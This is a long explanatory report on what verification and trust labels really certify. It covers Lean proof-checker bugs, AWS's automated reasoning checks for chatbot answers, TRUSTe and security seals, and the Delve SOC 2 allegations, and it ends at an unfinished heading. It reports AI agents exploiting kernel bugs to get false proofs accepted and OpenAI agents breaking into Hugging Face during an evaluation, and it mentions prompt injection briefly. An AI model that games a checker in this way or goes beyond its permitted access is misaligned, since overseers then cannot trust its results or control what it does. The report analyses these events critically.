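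Brossard takes the episode as proof that checking with a second program was not enough. Lean's developers answer that a second checker still works if people keep both programs up to date, because a cheat then needs two separate bugs. Their answer is convincing for accidental errors. If each checker independently missed one bad proof in a thousand, together they would miss one in a million. But this calculation doesn't apply to a cheat, who can keep searching for a proof that both checkers accept. In August nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built from one kernel bug, but accepted a false proof based on another bug.

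The number of checkers can also be misleading because some share code or design. lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean, had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the official design. Lean's test site listed 36 entries in late November, including several near-duplicates. Fifteen of the 36, among them the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite.

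More bugs are likely. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, commented that "This is going to keep happening", since AI models are good at exploiting such flaws. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Human judgement has helped so far, because anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could see the cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a bet that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny.

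### How Amazon checks a chatbot's answers

A Lean proof starts from a formal statement, but a chatbot's answer is in ordinary English, so someone or something has to translate it before a machine can check it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does both. A bank might use it to compare a chatbot's answers about mortgages with the bank's lending rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* outlines the process, which An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain in more detail:

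1. A language model turns the company's policy document into variables and logical rules. The company can inspect, test and correct them.
2. Several language models each translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into formal premises and a conclusion. If the translations don't agree, the service reports that the text is ambiguous. By default, three out of three must agree.
3. A solver, a program that determines what follows from a set of logical formulas, tests the conclusion against the rules. The answer is "valid" if it must be true, "invalid" if it contradicts the rules, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false.

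Only the third step is a mathematical proof. The first two are statistical because they rely on language models, which usually read English correctly but may make mistakes. Agreement among three models makes an error less likely, but all three may misread a sentence in the same way.

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax is added at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no. The answer looks right, since the total is $35.75, and two of Anthropic's Claude models judged it valid.

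But the park also sells $1 admission credits for 60 cents each. Using them reduces the senior discount to 25%, but a visitor who buys 15 credits pays only $35.34 in total. The solver found this option and correctly returned "satisfiable", while the language models got the answer wrong.

The result still depends on the translation. The policy applies the tax to the "final expense", which An and colleagues read as the $32.13 that the visitor spends before tax. A model could instead translate it as the $38.13 admission fee before credits. The total with credits would then be $35.94, so the visitor could not get in with or without them, and the solver would prove that "no" is valid. Both proofs would be correct for the rules the solver received, but only one can match what the park means by "final expense".

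The rules can also leave something out entirely. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might mark this as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

### What the 99% measures

AWS wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that automated reasoning tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". That is true of the solver but not of the translation. Translation is enough of a problem that AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool for customers who often get ambiguous results.

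AWS began claiming up to 99% accuracy with the full launch in August 2025. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) also promised "provable assurance". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) described the figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS was still using the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), but none of these announcements defines it.

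The closest match in the research paper is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness, the percentage of all checked answers that the service did not wrongly judge "valid". In their main test, the service wrongly judged 10 of 1,689 answers "valid" (0.6%), so its soundness was 99.4%.

Failing to approve a correct answer doesn't count as an error under this measure, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. The table shows how much this matters. Its last row is hypothetical, and the others come from An and colleagues.

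| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were right | Share of valid answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, no solver | 400 | 35 | 92.0% | 35.4% | 97.9% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | None given | 0% | 100% |

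A customer who reads "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" would probably expect the service to recognise 99 of every 100 correct answers. In this test it approved about 15. Its overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%, while approving every answer would have scored 67%. About one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong, compared with the one in 100 that the 99% claim might suggest.

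Amazon designed the service to be cautious. An airline that could be sued over a wrong promise about refunds may be willing to send many correct answers back for rewriting to avoid a few bad ones. The service also explains why it withheld approval, which helps the chatbot improve the answer. An and colleagues publish the low figures alongside the high one, and a company that carefully corrects its own rules might do better than they did in the test. The announcements are the problem, because they call the high figure "accuracy" and place it next to the word "provable".

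The test also compared Amazon's service with a language model working alone, without a solver. The model was right in 92.0% of its approvals and the service in 94.4%, but with so few wrong approvals, that gap could easily be chance. Requiring three translations to agree cut the service's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut the right ones by almost half. If the solver works correctly, every wrong approval must come from the rules, the translation or a mistake in the test's answer key.

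### Verified output and a verified AI system

When Amazon's service approves an answer, it approves only that answer, not the chatbot that gave it. Likewise, a Lean proof supports only the theorem it proves, whoever wrote the proof. The theorem about lean-zip covers a vast number of possible inputs, but it applies only to that program, and the agents that wrote lean-zip could still put a serious flaw in the next program they write.

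*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) discusses two events from 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July, and OpenAI's models produced major mathematical proofs. Lean checks the proofs without relying on the models' good behaviour, so the break-in is no reason to doubt the proofs, and the proofs are no evidence that the models behave well.

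Checking an output can be quick because the checker examines only one finished object. To verify an AI system, someone would have to show that it could never break a given rule in any situation. Lean's kernel presents a simpler version of this problem. It can check a particular proof in minutes, but the claim that it never accepts a false proof is about the whole program, and it turned out to be wrong several times in one summer. The kernel is also small and has an exact specification, while a large language model has no comparable specification for most of what people want from it, such as honesty.

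A correct output also reveals little about how the AI produced it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can check the proof's mathematics by running Lean. But that check can't show whether OpenAI drew on unpublished work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, which OpenAI denies.

Checked outputs are still very useful because they let people benefit from an AI they have no reason to trust, as long as the specification is right. But a company that called its chatbot "formally verified" because it used Amazon's service would be claiming far more than the service provides. AWS tells customers that the checks don't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the chatbot reads, and can't tell whether an answer is off-topic. The service also returns only a verdict, and the customer's own software has to block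 bad answers, so a company could check every answer and still send out the ones marked "invalid".

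## Privacy and security seals on websites

A seal is a badge that a third party issues for display on a website or product. Online shops displayed seals long before anyone called a smart contract "audited". Researchers have measured both how risky the sites with seals were and how shoppers behaved when they saw one, which has not been done for most other labels. Most of the evidence dates from 2006 to 2014, and several of the seal services have since changed or closed, so it is a poor guide to any particular seal sold today.

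### What TRUSTe certified

TRUSTe, which started in California in 1997, sold the best-known privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. To earn it, a site had to disclose what personal data it collected and how it used the data, give visitors some choice, and take part in TRUSTe's complaints procedure. The certificate meant that TRUSTe had judged the site's stated data practices to meet its programme rules. A certified site could pass visitors' email addresses to other companies if its privacy policy allowed it, and the policy of one such site, Maxmoolah, did.

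TRUSTe described the seal to consumers in broader terms. *FTC Enters Another Settlement Agreement Arising Out of Alleged Privacy Misrepresentations* (2014), a post on the privacy law blog Workplace Privacy Report, quotes TRUSTe's website as saying that a visitor who saw the seal could be confident that the site "respects your online privacy". The post itself describes the seal even more broadly, as indicating a safe place for an online transaction. Yet *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

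### Were certified sites safer?

Edelman, of Harvard Business School, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the websites most popular with users of a large US internet provider. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

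| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were thus about 2.2 times as likely to fail SiteAdvisor's tests as sites without it. The 95% confidence interval from these counts is 1.7 to 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap also remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

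Site complexity partly explains why certified sites did worse in Edelman's study. A site with forms and downloads can fail in more ways than a page of plain text, and it may also have more reason to buy a privacy seal, just as complex smart-contract protocols are more likely to hire an auditor. When Edelman compared only sites that had forms or downloads, the certified ones still did worse, but a rough conversion of his coefficients gives about 1.5 times the risk, compared with "more than twice as likely" in his abstract.

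Edelman disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor was a for-profit company that offered consumers another guide to safe websites, so it stood to gain if people lost faith in TRUSTe's seal. Automated tests leave little room to favour individual sites, but Edelman chose which tests to use as the measure of trust.

BBBOnline, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau, offers an interesting contrast. Its privacy rules did not restrict spyware or the volume of email either, but applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. If BBBOnline's members really were safer, the vetting is a likelier reason than the rules. But about seven of the 287 would have failed at the general rate, and the difference between seven and three could easily be chance. (For sites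 with forms or downloads, Edelman's table has a minus sign before the BBBOnline result, which contradicts his text. It is probably a misprint, because the standard error fits a positive figure better.)

BBBOnline's stricter privacy scheme also stayed small, issuing only 631 certificates. It built up a backlog of applications and eventually closed to new applicants. BBBOnline's separate Reliability seal had about 50,000 members, which it scrutinised less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

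### Whom a cheap seal attracts

Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to adverse selection, in which an easily obtained label attracts less trustworthy firms. Suppose a seal costs $1,000 a year, the certifier checks very little, and shoppers who trust the seal bring a typical shop 100 extra orders a year. An honest shop that makes $8 per order would earn an extra $800, less than the fee. A dishonest shop that makes $30 per order, because it also sells its customers' addresses, would earn an extra $3,000. The dishonest shop would buy the seal, and so would a few honest shops large enough to get the extra orders needed to cover the fee.

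Suppose that 50 of 1,000 shops are dishonest, and that 24 dishonest shops and 76 honest ones buy the seal. Then 24% of the 100 shops with the seal are dishonest, compared with 26 (2.9%) of the 900 without it. A shopper who looks for the seal is much more likely to choose a dishonest shop than a shopper who ignores it, even if every shop that displays it follows the certifier's written rules.

Edelman derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. A seal should raise a shopper's estimate of a site only if

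P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites must be more likely to hold the seal than untrustworthy ones. In his data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones did.

If shoppers noticed this, they would ignore the seal and nobody would pay for it. Edelman suggests that some shoppers never notice and that others learn slowly, still trusting a seal because its first holders were reputable. The history of TRUSTe's membership partly supports him. None of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but this is weak evidence, because fewer than one would be expected at the general rate of 2.5%. The rise from 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006 is better evidence. (The 3.4% covers TRUSTe's whole list, while the 5.4% covers only the certified sites in the internet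 provider's sample.) Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour, though, so he can't show how they behaved when they first got the seal.

The certifier had a financial incentive to approve sites, since it earned a fee only for those it certified. A marketplace that awards its own badge has other sources of income and can see how its sellers perform, but it still has to choose the badge's criteria. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) explains why eBay redesigned its quality badge. The old badge relied heavily on customer reviews, which can reflect things outside a seller's control, and eBay thought this was unfair to sellers. At the time, the badge was the only sign of a seller's reputation on the search results page, so its criteria strongly affected who got the sales.

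### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman first published his results in September 2006, and TRUSTe disputed them the same day or soon after. TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous in a blog post, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first.

Both figures are compatible with the finding. In the example above, if the certifier rejects 12 of the 100 applicants and every rejection is correct, 12 of the 88 shops with a seal are still dishonest, or 13.6%, compared with 4.2% of shops without one. The certifier would have to catch 20 of the 24 dishonest applicants to make the two groups equally risky.

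The compulsory changes suggest that certification had some effect on each site. But a change could be anything from rewording a paragraph in a privacy policy to ending the sale of customers' data, and TRUSTe did not report how many sites did either. A site could also improve and still be worse than the average site that never applied.

TRUSTe's better argument concerns scope. By Edelman's own comparison of the rules, TRUSTe did not restrict bundling spyware with downloads or sending huge numbers of emails. After SiteAdvisor gave Maxmoolah an email address, it received 485 messages a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. Most of the 50 failures therefore show that the seal was a bad guide to spam and spyware, not that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. That still matters if shoppers took the seal as a general sign of safety. Edelman says they seemed to, but he did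 not survey any.

TRUSTe did little to correct that impression. In a comment under its post, a reader called Lampie complained of finding nothing on TRUSTe's website that said the seal did not cover software. In the post, TRUSTe acknowledged that some software problems went beyond its website requirements and said a new programme would deal with them.

Gratis Internet is a more damaging example than the spammers because it broke the kind of promise the seal covered. It sold the personal details of 7.2 million users although its privacy policy ruled this out. Edelman writes that TRUSTe investigated Gratis in 2004, after complaints, and cleared it. TRUSTe replied that it had publicly expelled Gratis before New York's attorney general sued the company. These accounts may both be true, since TRUSTe could have expelled Gratis after clearing it.

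TRUSTe also responded to Edelman about four certified sites he had criticised by name. It said that two had left the programme, a third had been listed as a member by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software for review. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a post on his website, that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and that TRUSTe need never have certified it. Carolyn Hodge, who sided with TRUSTe in the comments, acknowledged that some companies had left the programme because Edelman pointed them out. TRUSTe deserves credit for that, but an outsider had found problems at certified sites before TRUSTe acted on them.

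### Reviews that did not take place

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, endorsed private seal schemes in 1999 and cited TRUSTe's as an example. In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over charges that the company had deceived consumers.

The main charge in the FTC's *Complaint* was that TRUSTe skipped annual reviews in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013, although its published rules required every site with a seal to be recertified each year. The second charge was that TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. Some of those policies said so until autumn 2013.

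TRUSTe said that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and all involved clients with multi-year contracts. According to SecurityWeek, its chief executive, Chris Babel, added that over 90% of those clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed the vast majority of them every other year. If so, most seals were up to date at any given time, but shoppers could not tell which ones.

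The FTC's *Decision and Order* of March 2015 required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. It also forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how, or how often, it reviews companies. TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The case is about whether the label was accurate, not how risky the sites were, since the FTC did not allege that the unreviewed sites had mistreated anyone's data. As with libcrux's status file, the inaccuracy would have misled careful readers most, because a shopper who clicked on the seal reached a TRUSTe page that confirmed the certificate and linked to the rules, including the one requiring annual reviews.

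### What shoppers do when they see a seal

Early research on shoppers used questionnaires and simulated shops, with mixed results. *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management* (Özpolat, 2011) describes a 2002 study by Kimery and McCord, with 622 responses, that tested a privacy statement and seals from TRUSTe, the Better Business Bureau and the security company VeriSign. Only the TRUSTe seal increased trust. Another study found that privacy seals had no significant effect.

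Özpolat had much better data, from a 2007 experiment in which a large seal company randomly showed or hid its seal when people visited 493 online shops. All the shops had passed the company's review, so the experiment changed only whether visitors saw the seal.

Shoppers completed 25.1% of the 142,497 carts they filled with the seal visible and 23.3% of the 145,672 they filled without it, a relative increase of about 7.5%. After adjusting for shop size, cart value and other factors, Özpolat found that the seal raised the odds of completion (completed carts divided by abandoned ones) by 15.5%. He calculates from this that a seal would bring a typical shop 11.2% more revenue, but the unadjusted counts suggest a smaller gain. The data leave out visitors who never put anything in a cart, so the effect on all visitors could be larger or smaller.

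Trust seals helped most at small shops and with new customers, who had the least other information to go on. Özpolat and Jank report in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* that displaying more than two seals can reduce purchases. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (2013), by Özpolat and other co-authors, reports strong evidence that a seal made a purchase more likely, based on a randomized experiment with 9,098 shopping sessions at a single retailer.

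The experiments show that seals change behaviour, but the extra purchases were not necessarily a mistake. The company in the 493-shop experiment checked each shop's identity, finances and track record, and its seal could come with a bond that protected the purchase. A shopper who learns this has good reason to be less wary. If purchases rise by 7.5%, shoppers' total expected losses still fall as long as shops with the seal are at least 7% less risky than shops without it, but nobody measured whether they were.

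The TRUSTe seal increased trust in Kimery and McCord's study, while Edelman found that sites with the seal were riskier than average. Together these findings suggest overconfidence, but only tentatively, because Kimery and McCord's participants were looking at simulated shops, and their trust in a shop may have had little to do with the spam and spyware that SiteAdvisor measured.

### What the security scans missed

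Security seals, unlike privacy seals, are meant to show that a company has scanned the site and found no known weaknesses or malicious software. *Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 paper by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten companies that sold such seals for $84 to $2,388 a year. It found 8,302 websites that used them, over a third of which were shops.

To test the scans, the researchers built a web shop with twelve deliberate flaws and obtained seals or free trials from eight of the companies. The best scan found five of the eleven flaws that applied to it, and two scans found none. Half of the companies missed a textbook case of SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands in a web address. Two of the four companies that claimed to look for malicious software missed it, and a third found it only after the researchers gave it direct access to the server.

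The researchers chose the flaws themselves, so these scores don't measure the share of real weaknesses the scans would catch. Automated scanning in general was part of the problem. Three popular scanning tools found five or six of the eleven flaws that applied to them, only slightly more than the best seal company. A shop that fixed every flaw the best company reported would still have had seven of the twelve flaws when it displayed the seal.

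Before they built the test shop, Van Goethem and colleagues asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. They spent at most eight hours on each and found severe flaws in seven. At three of the four shops in this group, they could order goods or services at prices they chose. At another shop, they found a flaw before testing began, when the apostrophe in a word like "don't" in their message caused a database error. Nine volunteers are too few to represent all sites with seals, and the researchers did not attack any sites without seals for comparison.

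They did make a larger comparison from the outside, pairing 2,238 sites that had seals with sites of the same type and similar popularity that had none. Sites with seals more often protected their cookies from malicious scripts (42% against 30%), but less often used tokens that stop another website from submitting a form in a visitor's name (6% against 12%). They also did slightly worse on a third precaution. The other measures showed no significant difference. A security seal therefore indicated very little about how careful a site was. This is a milder result than Edelman's, although it concerns precautions rather than break-ins.

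When a scan found a flaw and the site's owner did not fix it within a few days, most companies made the seal invisible, so visitors saw what looked like a site that had never bought one. But the seal's code stayed on the page, where an attacker could detect the change automatically. Van Goethem and colleagues checked all 8,302 sites every day for two months and saw seals appear or disappear on 333 of them. Some seals may have disappeared because contracts expired, but an attacker could use the same method to list sites that had probably just failed a security scan.

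## Delve: allegations of fabricated security reports behind compliance badges

A company that holds other businesses' data usually has to show that it keeps the data safe. In the US it often does this with a SOC 2 report from an outside accounting firm, which it advertises with a badge on its website. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining these reports, of fabricating them for hundreds of clients. The accusation goes further than TRUSTe's failure to carry out some of its annual reviews, because auditors allegedly signed conclusions that Delve's software had written before anyone did any testing. Delve denies the accusation.

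### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the standards come from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. A control is a rule or safeguard, such as cancelling the passwords of employees who leave. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a company's management describes its system and asserts that its controls are adequate, and an accounting firm then gives an opinion on those claims.

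A Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. Suppose a company promises to cancel passwords within a day of an employee leaving. For a Type I report, the auditor asks whether the company's procedure would achieve that. For a Type II report covering January to March, the auditor also picks some people who left in those months and checks when their passwords stopped working. If nobody left, the auditor notes in the report that there was nothing to test.

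A company's management has a lot of control over the scope of its SOC 2 report. In OneTrust's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025), the auditor makes the software company responsible for choosing the criteria, listing the controls and identifying the risks. The criteria come from five areas (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and many reports cover only security.

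A SOC 2 report is therefore an attestation, an auditor's signed opinion on claims made by the company examined. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an accountant stresses that this is different from a certificate that the company has met a fixed standard. Even a favourable opinion gives only "reasonable assurance" that the controls achieve what the company promised its customers.

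### What a company may advertise

SOC 2 reports are for readers who already know something about the system and its risks, such as customers and business partners. In an older brochure, the AICPA suggests a less detailed version, called SOC 3, for marketing. But a company with a SOC 2 report may also display an AICPA logo. Probo's *Can you put a SOC 2 logo on your website?* (2026) summarises the terms. The company must register with the AICPA, and it can't use the logo if the auditor's opinion was qualified, meaning the auditor had a significant reservation. It must also take the logo down after 12 months without a new report.

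A company can follow all these terms and still mislead visitors. The general logo requires only one SOC report of any kind, according to AICPA's *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026). That could be a SOC 1 report, which concerns controls relevant to customers' financial statements. In April 2026 the AICPA added a SOC 2 logo, but a company can earn it with a Type I report or a Type II report on security alone. If the auditor tests the controls from January to March and signs the report in April, the logo can stay up until the following April, more than a year after the last day tested.

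When companies register to use its logo, the AICPA now asks for the name and licence number of the accountant who signed their report. Probo, which sells compliance software, guesses that the AICPA will use these details to find unlicensed auditors. It also guesses that very few companies showing the logo ever registered, but gives no count.

### The allegations and the documents behind them

The accusations come from *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), a Substack post by someone who worked for one of Delve's clients and compared notes with people at other clients. In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of clients that a Delve spreadsheet linking to draft audit reports was open to the public. deepdelver analysed the drafts and counted 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

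The post's most striking figure, 493 matches out of 494 drafts, comes from deepdelver's search for only one sentence, about endpoint security. That sentence appears in the section where a company describes its own system, and clients might innocently share template wording there. The spreadsheet also included tests and repeated attempts, so the number of real companies was probably lower than 494.

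The 259 Type II drafts are better evidence, because the matching text is in the section for the auditor's own tests. All 259 contain the same conclusion, that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had occurred, with the same grammatical mistake ("because there no security incidents"). deepdelver accepts that 259 companies might have gone three months without an incident. If each company had a 1% chance of an incident in that period, the chance that none had one would be about 7%.

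But according to the same drafts, no client lost a customer or significantly changed its staff's roles. If each company had just a 5% chance of losing a customer in three months, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about one in 590,000. The sentences were most likely default text.

Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict, tests and results before the client had supplied a description, a diagram or a signature. This alone doesn't prove that the conclusions came before the evidence, since a client could have uploaded evidence to Delve's platform first. The test entries are harder to explain. In one, somebody had entered "g" as the company name, and the software produced a draft that included an "Independent Service Auditor's Report", although nobody could have examined a company by that name.

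Default text in a draft does no harm if an auditor later replaces it with real findings, but deepdelver says the final reports match the drafts. The post compares the two for only a few companies, including the payments company Ziina, whose final report differed only in having the auditor's digital signature.

Delve also hosted "trust pages", public lists of a client's security measures. deepdelver's company could publish a full list before doing any work, and the list included a penetration test (an attempt by hired testers to break in) that never took place. By deepdelver's account, the page helped the company close deals. Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that deepdelver found identical SOC 2 controls on 321 of 322 public trust pages.

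deepdelver is an angry former customer who admits to having misled others. The company adopted Delve's template minutes for a board meeting that never happened, and it kept quiet when Delve's software gave its customers false answers about security. These admissions make the account of that one company more believable, because they reflect badly on the author. They don't show how other clients behaved.

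### Delve's reply

Delve answered on 20 March, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* compares the company's role to a software supplier's. Delve says it collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the client to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also says the templates come from the auditors, and that overlap between reports is to be expected because most modern compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards. It calls the board minutes and policies "starting points" that clients are responsible for correcting.

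This is a good answer to the 493 matches, but it doesn't explain the 259 identical sets of results. Two companies can sensibly have the same control, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves, but they are much less likely to have had the same experience with it. Who wrote the template also matters little. If auditors use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because they have not considered each client's risks, the work breaks professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026).

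Delve's tone changed within two weeks, when its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* for falling short of the company's own standard. Kaushik said that Delve was removing some auditors from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Delve has confirmed that the spreadsheet was real. In the statement, Kaushik accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences and stealing the spreadsheet, but in the December email that deepdelver reproduces, Kaushik had blamed human error for making it public.

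### What is established

| Claim | Evidence for it | Delve's position |
|---|---|---|
| A Delve spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports | The leaked spreadsheet | Agrees |
| Delve's software put auditors' conclusions into drafts automatically | Drafts for made-up companies | Says that it used templates provided by auditors |
| Final reports repeated the drafts | Comparisons for a few clients | Says that auditors alone issue final reports |
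| Auditors signed without doing the tests | Identical results in 259 drafts | Denies it |
| Clients submitted evidence of events that never happened | deepdelver's account of one company | Says that clients had to correct the templates |

The leaked drafts make it very likely that the software wrote conclusions automatically. The most important question, whether auditors then did the tests, is still open. To settle it, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers, which should show what they examined for each client and when.

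The AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy, so its inquiry mainly threatens the auditors. The startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it in early April, according to Infinity Compliance, a trade site. The split suggests that Y Combinator lost confidence in Delve, but it doesn't show that Delve committed fraud.

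Accountants had worried about template reports before the scandal. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some reports that "you can compare any five" and find them the same apart from the client's logo. O'Brien did not name Delve, and Schellman competes with the cheap auditors he was criticizing. But the article suggests that the problem extends beyond one startup, since it describes dozens of vendors promising "compliance" within weeks or even hours, though accountants never use that word in SOC 2 examinations.

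### LiteLLM's badges and the malware

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets programmers use many AI models through one interface. Its website displayed compliance badges obtained through Delve. In March 2026, the same month as the allegations, attackers inserted malware into some of LiteLLM's releases.

A company can have a careful auditor, a truthful report and good controls and still suffer an attack, so an attack alone does not prove that the badges were worthless. Management chooses which controls go into the report, and these may not include the ones that protect the release process. Even if the auditor had tested the release process and found it sound, the result would apply to an earlier period, and an attacker might still find a way around the controls.

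The attack is weak evidence that LiteLLM's report was worthless. Suppose the report was equally likely to be sound or worthless before the attack, and companies with sound reports suffer such attacks half as often as companies with worthless ones. The attack then raises the probability that the report was worthless from one half to two thirds. If the controls make little difference to this kind of attack, the probability hardly rises.

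LiteLLM also drew attention because it was attacked. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, so if 1% of companies suffer a serious attack each year, about 17 of its customers would be attacked annually even if all their reports were excellent. A control that the auditor claimed to have tested but that never existed would be better evidence against LiteLLM's report.

Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, suffered a data breach reportedly linked to the LiteLLM malware, according to *Mercor Data Breach* by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor. Hausfeld puts the stolen data at several terabytes. HR Dive counted at least four class actions in a California federal court by contractors who had found work through Mercor. Two of the suits filed on 1 April name only Mercor as a defendant, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. A court could decide those two on Mercor's own security, without considering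 whether LiteLLM's reports were genuine or whether anyone at Mercor had relied on the badges.

### Do buyers read the report?

A visitor to a website can see the badge but usually has to ask for the report. For example, deepdelver had to request the report for Lovable, which makes AI coding software. Programmers can install open-source software such as LiteLLM without contacting its makers, which means many of its users probably saw at most a badge.

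The evidence about corporate buyers is anecdotal. deepdelver's company found that "quite a few" large customers never looked at its report or trust page and just ticked an internal box. Others asked to see the penetration test and the risk assessment, and the company lost several deals while it was stuck in their security reviews. deepdelver also says that one of Delve's founders, while trying to keep a customer, claimed that nearly all Fortune 500 companies accept Delve's reports blindly. That account is second-hand.

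Buyers' own forms encourage superficial answers. Agency, another compliance vendor, says that many security questionnaires include the question "Is your organization SOC 2 certified?" No such certificate exists, but a careless seller can tick "yes" instead of explaining that. The form also has no question about which type of report the seller has or what it covers.

McKenzie's *Delve into compliance theatre* discusses how demands for compliance spread from company to company. Some buyers may want a supplier's report mainly to satisfy their own customers or auditors and have no opinion about whether the supplier is secure, so accepting the report doesn't necessarily show overconfidence. However, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may bear the liability themselves.

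Reading the report would help most when the audit was sound but limited. According to deepdelver, Lovable's auditor, Prescient Assurance, wrote tests and conclusions specific to Lovable. But the company's description mentioned remote-access protections that Prescient did not test. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, stated in its draft report that the audit covered all five areas, but deepdelver found tests only for security. A buyer could find either gap by comparing the company's description with the auditor's list of tests.

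Reading a report is less useful when the report is fabricated, because it can look normal on its own. A careful reader of the Delve drafts might have noticed that the control on cyber insurance had a conclusion about cyber incidents, but the strongest evidence against the drafts came from comparing hundreds of files. The AICPA has told the accountants who inspect other firms' work that checking one SOC 2 engagement is often not enough, and that they should compare several, often about five, if they see warning signs. A buyer normally gets one report from each supplier, and two suppliers whose reports use the same template may have no customer who reads both.

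## Experiments on trust labels for AI products

Evidence about how buyers interpret SOC 2 badges is mostly anecdotal, but researchers have run experiments on how people respond to trust labels on AI products. In most of these experiments, a favourable label made people trust a product more and want to use it more. The products were usually imaginary, so researchers could not check whether they deserved the extra trust.

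### A survey before and after a label

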